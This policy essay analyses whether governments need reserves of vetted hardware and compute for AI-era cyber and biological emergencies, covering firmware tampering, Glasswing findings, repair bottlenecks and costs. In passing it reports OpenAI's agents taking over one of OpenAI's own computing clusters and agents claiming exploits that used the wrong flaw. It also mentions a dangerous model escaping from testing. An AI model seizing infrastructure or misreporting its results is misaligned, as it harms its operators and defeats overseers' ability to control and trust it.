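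Outside evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promise. Anthropic plans to have METR, an organisation that tests AI models, review its incidents independently. IFP wants CAISI to station staff inside the companies, and wants the companies to publish how they divide their compute among training, other research and customers. If OpenAI had published such a breakdown with a line for its alignment team, outsiders could have spotted the shortfall within months. But IFP would leave publication voluntary, so a company that was breaking its promise could stop publishing.

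Using several suppliers is the best protection against the failure of one. A hospital could get approval from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and try the same investigation on both companies' models before it needed either. Two suppliers may not be enough, since both companies had serious incidents in the same summer. A model with freely available weights, running on another provider's machines, would be a useful third option even if it were less capable. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing. That body could hold contracts with all the suppliers and decide which defenders to serve first.

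Several American suppliers could still become unavailable at the same time if the US government intervened. It has already issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders in other countries therefore have good reason to include at least one supplier, or one set of machines, outside American control.

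## The case for a stock of vetted hardware

During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, according to the Institute for Progress. After such a takeover, investigators would need machines that the agents had never reached, and a stock of vetted hardware could supply them. The stock might include servers, laptops, network switches and perhaps some accelerators.

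### Why wiping the disks may not be enough

Wiping a server's disks doesn't erase its firmware, the small programs stored elsewhere in the machine. One starts the server, and others run the network card and the drives. Another runs on a separate processor, the management controller, which lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software remotely.

Researchers have found malware hidden in firmware. In 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, which could survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard disk. In 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz described malware in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The malware blocked firmware updates while making the controller report that they had succeeded.

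A technician can get round a false report by rewriting the firmware through a direct connection to its memory chip, but that means opening every server. Replacing the servers may be quicker. In June 2023 Barracuda, which makes devices that filter email, told customers to replace any device that attackers had broken into, even if it had the latest patch. About 5 per cent of the devices in use showed signs of intrusion.

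Firmware attacks have been uncommon, partly because firmware differs between server models and few people know it well. AI that can find and exploit flaws with little help would weaken that protection.

### What Maersk needed in 2017

The Danish shipping company Maersk is the usual example of large-scale rebuilding. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that scrambled the data on disks, spread through its network. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. According to CIO Dive, Snabe said the job would normally take at least six months and that shipping volume fell by 20 per cent during the rebuild. The attack cost Maersk at least $250 million.

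SC Magazine reports that Maersk replaced its machines after NotPetya, but SecurityWeek reports that it reinstalled software on the ones it had. Maersk probably reinstalled software on most of them, because NotPetya damaged data rather than firmware, so the machines were usable once staff had wiped them. Wiping was also more practical than decryption. Microsoft broke the encryption, but staff would have had to decrypt each device separately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025).

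Maersk's recovery depended heavily on one server. The company had lost its domain controllers, which record who may log in and which machines belong to the network. Business Knowledge's *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown* recounts that staff eventually found an uninfected one in Ghana. A power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived.

Maersk's experience is therefore better evidence for keeping clean copies of essential records offline than for storing computers. If NotPetya had also altered firmware, the company might have needed 49,000 replacements, far more than a government would store for one victim. A few hundred clean machines could still have served as domain controllers, administrators' laptops and the most urgent port systems while staff checked the rest.

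A company could also buy new machines after an attack. This is sensible for laptops, because few attackers could tamper with the stock of every shop, but it is a poor plan for servers and accelerators while chips are scarce.

### Vetting a machine, step by step

Suppose an agency wants 1,000 vetted servers. It starts with provenance, the record of where each main component came from and who has handled it since. Staff check serial numbers against this record on delivery and investigate any gap or delay. An IFP essay on protecting AI systems proposes that the Commerce Department track AI components from factory to use, including the shipping routes on which someone could tamper with them. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the NSA had intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and fitted it with surveillance devices. Good records can expose a diverted parcel or a substituted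 part, but not a bribed worker in an approved factory.

The agency's engineers then inspect the servers. They compare the circuit boards with a board they know to be sound, X-ray some chips, and cut a few open to examine them under a microscope. Inspection catches counterfeit chips and added parts. But cutting a chip open destroys it, so the engineers can do this to only a sample.

Sampling works poorly against a careful attacker. If someone has altered one of the 1,000 servers, a random sample of 50 has a 5 per cent chance of including it. If they have altered ten, the sample still has about a 60 per cent chance of missing them all, and the engineers would have to examine about 260 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even when they examine a chip under a microscope, they may miss a malicious circuit, because Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and the circuit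 might need very few.

The next step is to measure the firmware by computing its hash, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the hash matches the one the manufacturer publishes, the firmware is the manufacturer's own. The engineers should read the file straight from the memory chip, since a compromised controller could return a clean copy. A match doesn't prove that the manufacturer's version is safe. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in an update that the software company SolarWinds then signed and distributed. The update would have passed this test, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

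Attestation works here as it does on rented machines, and it lets the agency repeat the check without opening the server. But the agency has to trust the chip that produces the signature. If someone built a malicious circuit into the chip at the factory, the chip would still produce valid signatures, because the circuit isn't part of the firmware the chip measures.

The agency then packs each server in a box with numbered seals and stores it under guard, with no network connection. A broken seal shows that someone has opened the box, but seals can't confirm what was inside when the agency closed it. Stored machines also miss software fixes. Many PCs and servers check their start-up software against Microsoft certificates issued in 2011, which began to expire in June 2026. A server stored in 2024 would probably still start, but it would need new certificates to accept later fixes to its start-up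 software.

Before releasing a server, engineers measure its firmware again and install updates on an isolated network. They run a standard set of jobs, compare the results with those from a different make of machine, and watch for unexpected network traffic. These tests find failed parts and recent tampering, but they miss a malicious circuit that stays inactive until a certain date or signal. At 40 servers an hour, testing the whole stock would take 25 hours. The agency could instead retest a small batch every month and release the latest batch first.

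A determined state might still get a flaw past every step, but it would have to plant the flaw before the emergency, in equipment that it expected the agency to buy. Someone who breaks into a hospital with a stolen password can't do that. A new AI system can't have tampered with servers that went into storage before it was trained. This is the best argument for a vetted stock, but it holds only if the updates are clean too.

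### Discontinued and trusted chips

Armed forces already store chips, mainly because weapons stay in service much longer than commercial chips stay in production. When a manufacturer announces that it will stop making a part, the managers of a weapons programme can place one last order to cover the weapon's remaining life. Private companies also keep old parts. The distributor Rochester Electronics claims to have more than 15 billion devices in stock.

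A programme that runs out of vetted parts may have to buy from brokers, who are less reliable. In an investigation published in 2012, GAO set up a fictitious company and bought 16 military-grade parts through internet trading sites, and none of them was genuine.

The Pentagon has also paid for access to factories that it trusts. From 2004 it relied on IBM for its most advanced trusted chips. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi government investment company, and the Pentagon had to reconsider its arrangements. One advantage of a stock over a trusted supplier is that a change of ownership can't affect chips already in storage. However, a stock may suit missiles better than AI defence, because a missile's guidance computer can run much the same program for 30 years, while a defender may want to run a model released last month.

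### How electricity companies share transformers

Electricity companies have a similar problem with large power transformers, which change the voltage on long-distance lines. One can cost $10 million, and one utility paid over $400,000 to move one about 275 miles by road. A large utility reported that delivery times had grown from 12 to 18 months to between 18 and 36, according to GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023). Many companies therefore share spares, and GAO describes four schemes:

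| Scheme | Trigger for sharing | Members in 2022 or 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | An act of terrorism and a presidential declaration of emergency or grid security emergency | 57 owners |
| SpareConnect | An emergency or other unusual failure, with terms left to the owners | 120 owners |
| RESTORE | A catastrophe or physical attack that cuts off customers or affects the grid's stability | 18 companies |
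| Grid Assurance | An event that the subscriber declares, such as a cyberattack or earthquake | 31 companies |

STEP requires its members to share spares, but only after an act of terrorism. In December 2022 an attack on two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power. Investigators were still looking for a motive in early 2023, so a utility that had to show terrorism might have waited for months. Computer intrusions can be even harder to attribute. Grid Assurance avoids this delay because its subscribers declare their own emergencies and have already paid towards the spares.

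In 2015 Congress told the Energy Department to plan a national transformer reserve. The department's 2017 study instead recommended supporting the industry's voluntary efforts, backed by existing reliability standards. Grid Assurance (2017), which had a commercial interest because it sells subscriptions, approvingly quoted the study's explanation that this would be the most efficient and effective approach. According to National Law Review, the department also advised checking after a year whether the industry had made enough progress.

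Utilities and other companies later gave GAO more specific objections to a federal stock of transformers. Government purchases could lengthen the waiting list and raise prices. Transformers vary so much that the stock would need many types, and some utilities thought it would duplicate what the industry already did. If several utilities lost transformers at once, officials would have to choose which ones to supply.

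Computers avoid some of these difficulties. A server fits in a van, and a hospital and a water company can use the same server model. The objection about prices applies fully to accelerators but much less to laptops.

The voluntary approach also left out some utilities. None of the cooperatives or municipal utilities that GAO interviewed had joined a sharing scheme. Some worried about cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the schemes. The Energy Department couldn't identify anything it had done to help these utilities. The Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America’s Power Grid* makes a similar complaint and calls for a larger reserve of grid equipment. A hardware stock that big companies ran for themselves would probably leave out small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers.

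Some of the smaller utilities suggested a federal stock of mobile substations, which travel on trailers and could fill the gap until a permanent replacement arrived. The computing equivalent would be a few portable sets of servers, switches and laptops that could run a hospital's essential systems while it rebuilt its network. This seems a better model than the "strategic virtual reserve" that the president's National Infrastructure Advisory Council has proposed for transformers. According to Utility Dive, the government would promise to buy from domestic manufacturers if their orders slowed. A similar promise for servers would help keep factories open, but it wouldn't make clean servers immediately available in an emergency.

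### Testbeds and a verifiable data centre

The IFP essay comes close to proposing a stock of vetted accelerators. It suggests that the government might build "strategic reserves of critical AI components", like the petroleum reserve, to allow a quick and secure surge in capacity. The essay covers the idea in one sentence and doesn't specify which components to store, how many, or who could use them in an emergency.

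The Institute for Progress describes two other projects in more detail. Both could produce vetted machines or better ways to vet them, but their purpose is to check compliance with agreements. If the United States and China agreed to limit automated AI research, for example, each would want to know what the other's chips were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter treaty under which governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Those records would also help an agency establish a chip's provenance.

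The first project is a set of hardware testbeds, coordinated by a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders, where engineers could build monitoring devices and then try to defeat them. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million, so few researchers can afford to break one. In a later competition, teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving another team had cheated.

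The testbeds would be useful for showing which checks an expert can evade, but their machines don't belong in a vetted stock, because experts will have spent months tampering with them. The second project, a fully verifiable data centre, would be a better source of equipment. Its builders would combine the monitoring methods in one working site, and US intelligence agencies would look for ways to get round them.

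One of those methods, rerunning a small share of a data centre's jobs elsewhere and comparing the answers, would suit emergency work well. If a compromised server falsified one job in 100, rerunning 300 random jobs would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. But the comparison would miss a server that gave correct answers while copying the data to an attacker. A data centre could satisfy a treaty inspector that nobody is training a forbidden model and still be unsafe for a defender, who needs to know that nobody else controls the machine. The field is also very young, and the Institute estimates that barely 50 people work on it worldwide.

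The Institute's proposal for a highly secure government cluster is closer to an emergency reserve. Developers could move sensitive model weights there if they had to, and researchers could test a dangerous model with less risk of it escaping. The Institute cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a first version would cost $37 million to $50 million. It suggests that AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers donate the hardware.

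### Old or new, uniform or mixed

An agency that built a stock would have to decide how old the equipment should be. Researchers have had years to find the flaws in older chips, but current models may not fit on them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. It would need 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips, which date from 2020, and a server usually holds eight. Four B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would be enough. The A100 also lacks the H100's memory protections. But a model with 30 billion weights would fit on a single A100 and might be good enough to sort through a hospital's login records.

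The agency must also choose how many kinds of machine to buy. With 1,000 identical servers, it needs only one set of spare parts, one list of approved hashes and one version of its software, but a single flaw could put the entire stock at risk. Buying from several manufacturers may not help if they all use the same supplier. In 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in management software made by AMI that allowed attackers to take control of a server without a password. It affected servers from Asus, ASRock Rack and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting it.

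Two designs with different processors and management software would be a reasonable compromise, if each half of the stock could run the essential systems alone. Accelerators are harder to diversify, because Nvidia dominates the market and software written for its chips often needs changes to run well on others. The agency could keep a small number of accelerators and replace them often. Most of the money would be better spent on ordinary servers, switches and laptops, because they age more slowly and a hospital would need them first.

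## Whether defenders lack compute or something else

A compute reserve makes sense only if defenders will be short of compute in an emergency. Supporters expect a shortage because chips are scarce and models find more flaws when they can use more tokens. Sceptics think defenders will run short of other things first, such as people to check what the models find, permission to use data and models, and time to install patches on millions of machines. Both sides can cite good measurements from 2025 and 2026.

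### What a larger token budget achieves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how much extra compute helps models at hacking tasks. They let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

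Gains like these take more and more tokens. If doubling the budget from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds three percentage points, the next three points take another 10 million tokens and the three after that take 20 million. The cost is still small, though. Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a maintainer could run 1,000 of them for about $10,000.

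AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, judged by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14 hours. A model needs millions of tokens to do an hour of human work and billions to do a week's. A reserve would therefore matter most for long jobs, such as tracing an intruder through a whole network.

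Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

A newer model can also make up for limited compute. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest exercises in one set with only 2.5 million tokens. For some defenders, permission to use the latest model may help more than a large number of chips.

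### A contest that included repair

AISI's exercises test attack, but a defender also has to repair the flaws a model finds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested both finding and repairing flaws in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of C and Java code and wrote repairs without human help. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, in an average of 45 minutes each.

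DARPA's press release gives higher success rates, with 86 per cent of flaws found and 68 per cent repaired, rather than 77 and 61. The higher rates match the same counts, 54 found and 43 repaired, if the total was 63, so DARPA may have left out seven flaws.

Each successful task cost about $152. The teams spent $359,000 on computing, but only $82,000 went on language models. Much of the rest probably paid for ordinary processors, which compile programs and run them on large numbers of test inputs. A reserve of accelerators alone would have covered less than a quarter of that spending.

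The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. This was a serious weakness, because many encryption libraries and operating systems use C, but it has since shrunk. In October 2026 an OpenAI system generated repairs for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and is written mostly in C, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*.

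A repair counted in the contest as soon as it passed the organisers' tests, but in real life a maintainer has to accept it and users have to install it.

### What happened to 38,000 findings

Project Glasswing shows what happens after discovery. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the possible flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved some of the figures from May:

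| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repairs released | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94 per cent of them real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had the capacity to report.

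The number of repairs is in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how repairs are defined: Anthropic's ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the 629 include every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest. Even by the higher count, seven in eight reported flaws have no repair, though many of the reports are recent and the share repaired will probably rise.

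Maintainers are overloaded. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly, and that serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix.

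Poor reports add to maintainers' workload. Anthropic now sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 such reports described no vulnerability. Cornelißen's own scanning project checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it. The project reports that maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of its 120 findings. The sample is small and self-reported, but it suggests that time spent on checking leads to more repairs.

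Organisations with paid staff are much better at fixing flaws. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes between January and November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anthropic reported that companies using another of its models on their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage of people is therefore worst in volunteer projects, and a large software company could use extra compute much sooner than they could.

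Users still have to install the repairs. In mid-October, Linux developers fixed a flaw that let attackers take over some servers remotely, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, were still preparing their versions of the fix on 31 October, Hackaday reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes a US health research official as saying that healthcare takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

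InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument that AI makes these delays more dangerous, because agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Defenders could shorten some of the delay by using compute to test a patch on a copy of the hospital's systems. But someone would still have to schedule the restart of a machine that patients depend on.

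Defenders don't have to repair every flaw at once. By November, only around 200 of the about 95,000 flaws that entered the public catalogue in 2026 had reached the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. A model that could pick out the most dangerous flaws would save maintainers a lot of time, and this is one of the better uses for extra compute.

### The cost of searching 10,000 projects

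An illustrative calculation shows how much compute defenders might need. Suppose they want to search 10,000 software projects of 100,000 lines each, or a billion lines in all. At 10 tokens a line, one reading takes 10 billion tokens and 100 readings take a trillion. At $5 per million tokens, the search costs $5 million. If one accelerator processes 1,000 tokens a second, 1,000 accelerators finish in about 12 days.

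If the search produces 50,000 reports and an engineer needs four hours to check each one, checking takes 200,000 hours, or about 100 person-years. A thousand engineers would need five weeks. The defenders would need about 3,000 engineers to check reports as fast as the accelerators produce them.

Measured values change all of these figures:

| Item | First assumption | Measured value | Result for the example |
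|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens | $5 | About $0.20 in long runs (AISI) | $200,000 for a trillion tokens |
| Cost of the search | $5 million | $1.2 million for the Linux kernel (OpenAI) | About $30 million at the same intensity |
| Number of reports | 50,000 | 23,019 from over 1,000 projects (Anthropic) | Up to about 230,000 |
| Time to check 50,000 reports | 100 person-years | 6,376 reviews in a year at most (Anthropic) | Up to eight years at that pace |

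AISI's low price probably reflects discounts for text that a model rereads, which makes up much of a long run. The Linux figure is the most useful because it covers the whole process from search to repair. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents first picked out the security-relevant code that low-privileged users can reach, about 7 per cent of the kernel's 40 million lines. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30 hours. The system then wrote exploits to show which flaws would give an attacker full control of a machine.

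The 10,000 projects contain 25 times as much code as the kernel. If the agents searched it at the same intensity with the same machines, they would take about six weeks to find and reproduce about 43,000 flaws. A thousand engineers could check the results in a little over four weeks, so compute would be the tighter limit. These figures are rough because the kernel isn't typical software, but they show that a thorough search can need so much compute that a large team could check flaws faster than the agents find them.

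A team of 1,000 qualified engineers is unrealistic, because finding them would be harder than renting the accelerators. At four hours each, the 6,376 reviews for Anthropic would take about 13 people one year.

Compute would also become the limit if machines did most of the checking. If an engineer needed 20 minutes for each report instead of four hours, 50,000 reports would take about eight person-years. OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution about automated checking. In an early run, its agents claimed 200 successful exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one the agent was meant to test. OpenAI added an automatic check for this, but its researchers still review every exploit and every repair before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

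### How attack and defence scale

Attackers can buy compute too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model ground invasions and attacks on software, and find that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits if spending is low and the defender benefits if it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds in time. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10 per cent, the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw it can use. At 50 per cent the chance rises to 94 per cent, because the attacker finds far more flaws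 and the defender still misses half. At 99 per cent it falls to about 9 per cent, because the defender misses almost none.

This result depends on the defender repairing the flaws it finds. If it repairs only a fraction *r* of them, the probability for each flaw becomes *p*(1 − *rp*). When *r* is less than one half, this probability keeps rising until both sides find every flaw, so more searching on both sides always helps the attacker. Maintainers have so far repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic reported. That is well below half, though it is only a rough measure of *r* because some of those flaws are minor and many repairs are still on the way.

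A reserve would give compute to the defender alone, which always helps in this model. But with *r*, the share of discovered flaws that the defender repairs, at 12 per cent, even a search that found every flaw would remove only 12 per cent of the attacker's opportunities. If *r* were 60 per cent, the same search would remove five times as many. Until repair improves, a government would probably gain more from paying people to review and fix code than from buying more accelerators.

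Different searchers seem to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, although the rise may have been less sudden than this, because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, have also noticed researchers independently finding flaws that AI tools had already identified. Attackers with similar models can probably find these flaws too, so slow repair is dangerous. The overlap also suggests that a given model can find only a limited number of flaws. The hopeful half of the theory depends on this limit. A stronger model may then find new flaws, and defenders would again have to fix them before attackers found them.

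### What computing can and cannot speed up in biology

The Institute for Progress warns that some fields may favour the attacker because defenders can't develop or deploy their defences in time. Its main example is biology, where it notes that current models can already design working viral genomes, and that producing a countermeasure takes much longer than designing a genome.

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on about 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled the design of Moderna's vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Even if unlimited compute had made the design instant, it would have saved two days out of 11 months.

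Most of the remaining time went on manufacturing and trials. The final trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the virus to compare those who had the vaccine with those who didn't. The main analysis used 196 cases, and more accelerators wouldn't have shortened the wait for them.

Compute may save more time with drugs and antibodies, because a good shortlist spares a laboratory weeks of testing molecules that don't work. A drug already approved for another disease can reach a trial sooner, because doctors know a lot about its safety. But a prediction that a molecule will bind to a protein doesn't show that it will work as a treatment. Laboratories must still make the molecule and test it on live virus, and only a few laboratories have suitable containment rooms for a dangerous pathogen.

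A new pathogen would therefore sharply increase demand for compute in the first days and weeks, and forecasting its spread would continue to need a smaller amount. After that, a government would get more from spare laboratory space, vaccine factories and trial sites ready to enrol patients than from more compute. The COVID-19 consortium's organisers had learned that computers alone were not enough.

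### Reserves of people

Some US proposals would hold experts in reserve instead of chips. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which orders the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. ARI, an advocacy group, points out in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that Congress has neither funded the reserve nor established it in law, so a later president could easily drop it. ARI wants Congress to create a Cleared AI Talent Reserve, whose members would get security clearances before a crisis.

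The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a similar National AI Reserve Corps. It describes seven possible crises, including AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and the misuse of models to design biological agents. Each day would matter in such a crisis, but federal hiring typically takes months. The law already lets agencies bring in outside experts as consultants or borrow staff from universities, but clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow this down. The institute also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, which the government would sign with experts in advance and activate when it needed their help.

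Both plans deal with a real delay, and paperwork costs much less than a data centre. Their weakness is that many of the best candidates work for AI companies. If a company's model caused the emergency, the company would want to keep its security staff, and the government might not trust them to investigate their employer. A reserve could recruit more from universities and nonprofit research groups, but few people there have run the largest models.

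These reserves would also do little for volunteer maintainers, because they are meant to bring experts into government. Reviewing public code requires skill but no security clearance. The checking in the example would take about 1,200 engineers a month, and their employers could release them under agreements like those for military reservists. The engineers would need to practise on the projects beforehand, because someone new to an encryption library can do a lot of harm by repairing it badly.

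The US government's Gold Eagle programme, which began in July 2026, might give such people somewhere to work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the programme will set up a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. If the clearinghouse's staff merged duplicate reports and checked the rest before sending them to maintainers, the maintainers could spend their time on repairs. Several industry coalitions, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, have promised similar help.

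### Which emergencies would be short of compute

Compute is most likely to run short when many organisations need the same long investigation at once. A week of skilled work takes a model billions of tokens. If attackers broke into 2,000 hospitals in one week and each investigation used 10 billion tokens, the total would be 20 trillion. At 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator, that would take 1,000 accelerators almost eight months, or 10,000 accelerators a little over three weeks. The hospitals already have staff who know their networks, and a model can check much of its reconstruction of an attack against the records. They would still need permission to share patient data, but they could arrange that in advance. A single hospital could rent the compute it needed within hours, and would be much more likely to run out of clean machines and experienced investigators.

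Research on a misbehaving AI system could also be short of compute, because it takes many repeated runs. The developer usually has enough accelerators for this, but there would be a shortage if it had shut down its clusters or if outside researchers had to repeat the work independently. Extra accelerators would not help the outside researchers unless they also had the model's weights.

In a race to repair widely used software, whether defenders lack compute depends on who owns the code. A large company with thousands of engineers could make use of a sudden increase in compute. A volunteer project would first need people to review the findings, and a hospital running the software would need help installing the repair. For a new pathogen, extra compute would be valuable at the start, especially for choosing drugs and antibodies to test, but laboratory work and trials would soon limit how fast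 defenders could respond.

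## What a reserve costs and how fast it loses value

A reserve of 10,000 accelerators could investigate break-ins at 2,000 hospitals, as in the last example, in a little over three weeks. Owning that many would cost a government roughly $200 million a year. The Energy Department is already getting Equinox, a research machine with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA Announces Initiatives to Create and Build America's AI Infrastructure*. Whether a reserve is worth the money depends largely on how long the chips stay useful and what they are used for between emergencies.

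### The yearly bill for 10,000 accelerators

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so a reserve of 10,000 would need 20.8 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else, including the land and the building. At those rates, the reserve's hardware would cost $625 million and everything else $292 million. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives a higher hardware price, about $600,000 for a server with eight B200 chips. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost $750 million.

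The yearly cost has to spread these sums over the equipment's useful life and include the cost of the money tied up in it. In its model of a large US data centre, Epoch AI allows about 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building, which lasts longer. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that servers run at 71 per cent of capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent.

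| Part of the bill | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | 24 per cent of $625 million | $150 million |
| Building, land, power and cooling equipment | 13 per cent of $292 million | $38 million |
| Electricity | 148 million kilowatt-hours | $12 million |
| Total | | $200 million |

The table leaves out staff, maintenance, taxes and water. Epoch AI's full model includes them but still comes to only $8.5 million per megawatt, or $177 million for this reserve, presumably because it assumes cheaper equipment. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site with H100 chips, came to $10.8 million per megawatt, or $225 million. A total of $200 million is therefore a reasonable middle figure. It would leave about $20 million above the lower estimate for guards and technicians with security clearances, enough for 100 people at $200,000 each.

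Electricity is only 6 per cent of the bill, so switching the machines off between emergencies or moving them somewhere with cheaper power would save little. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs for a 100-megawatt site in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates, though its estimates are provisional.

Costs per chip are much higher at a small, very secure site. The centre proposed in the Federation of American Scientists paper would cost at least $67 million a year and have at most 512 chips. That is at least $130,000 a chip, compared with $20,000 for the reserve costed here. Much of the difference is the cost of staff, since the centre would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff to do research as well as run the machines.

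### Chips in a warehouse

A government could avoid the cost of a data centre by buying the chips and storing them in boxes, but the chips and their network make up three quarters of the total cost, and they lose value in storage. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given amount of AI computing falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, chips stored for three years would do about a third of the work that the same money could then buy.

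Defenders also couldn't use the chips quickly. They would first have to find a building with enough power and cooling, then install the racks, connect the network and test it all. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates from the research firm Bernstein that transformers take about 5 per cent of the capital cost, backup power supplies 4 per cent and cooling 4 per cent. Transformers are cheap compared with the chips, but none of the chips can run without one. One utility told GAO that a large transformer could take up to three years to arrive, though a site of this size could use smaller ones. CNAS notes that AI companies that expect to be short of power buy fewer chips, because they couldn't run them.

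It would be better to keep a powered building with some of its racks empty. The building and its equipment cost $38 million a year and can outlast several generations of chips. The empty racks would let staff install new machines before removing old ones. But an entirely empty building would not work as a reserve, because new orders for Nvidia's B300 take 26 to 40 weeks.

### How much better new chips are

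New chips also do more work per unit of energy. Rahman calculates in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. Electricity is such a small part of the total cost that the energy savings would rarely justify replacing a working chip. But the building's power supply is fixed, so chips that are twice as efficient could do twice as much work there.

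The gain on real work may be smaller. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) ran one 27-billion-weight model on several chips and estimated the economic value, after costs, of the work each chip did per megajoule. The estimates were about $536 for the B200, $402 for the H100 and $391 for the H200. The B200 is about two years newer than the H100 but produced only a third more value per megajoule, and the margins of error overlap. A larger model might benefit more from the B200's bigger memory.

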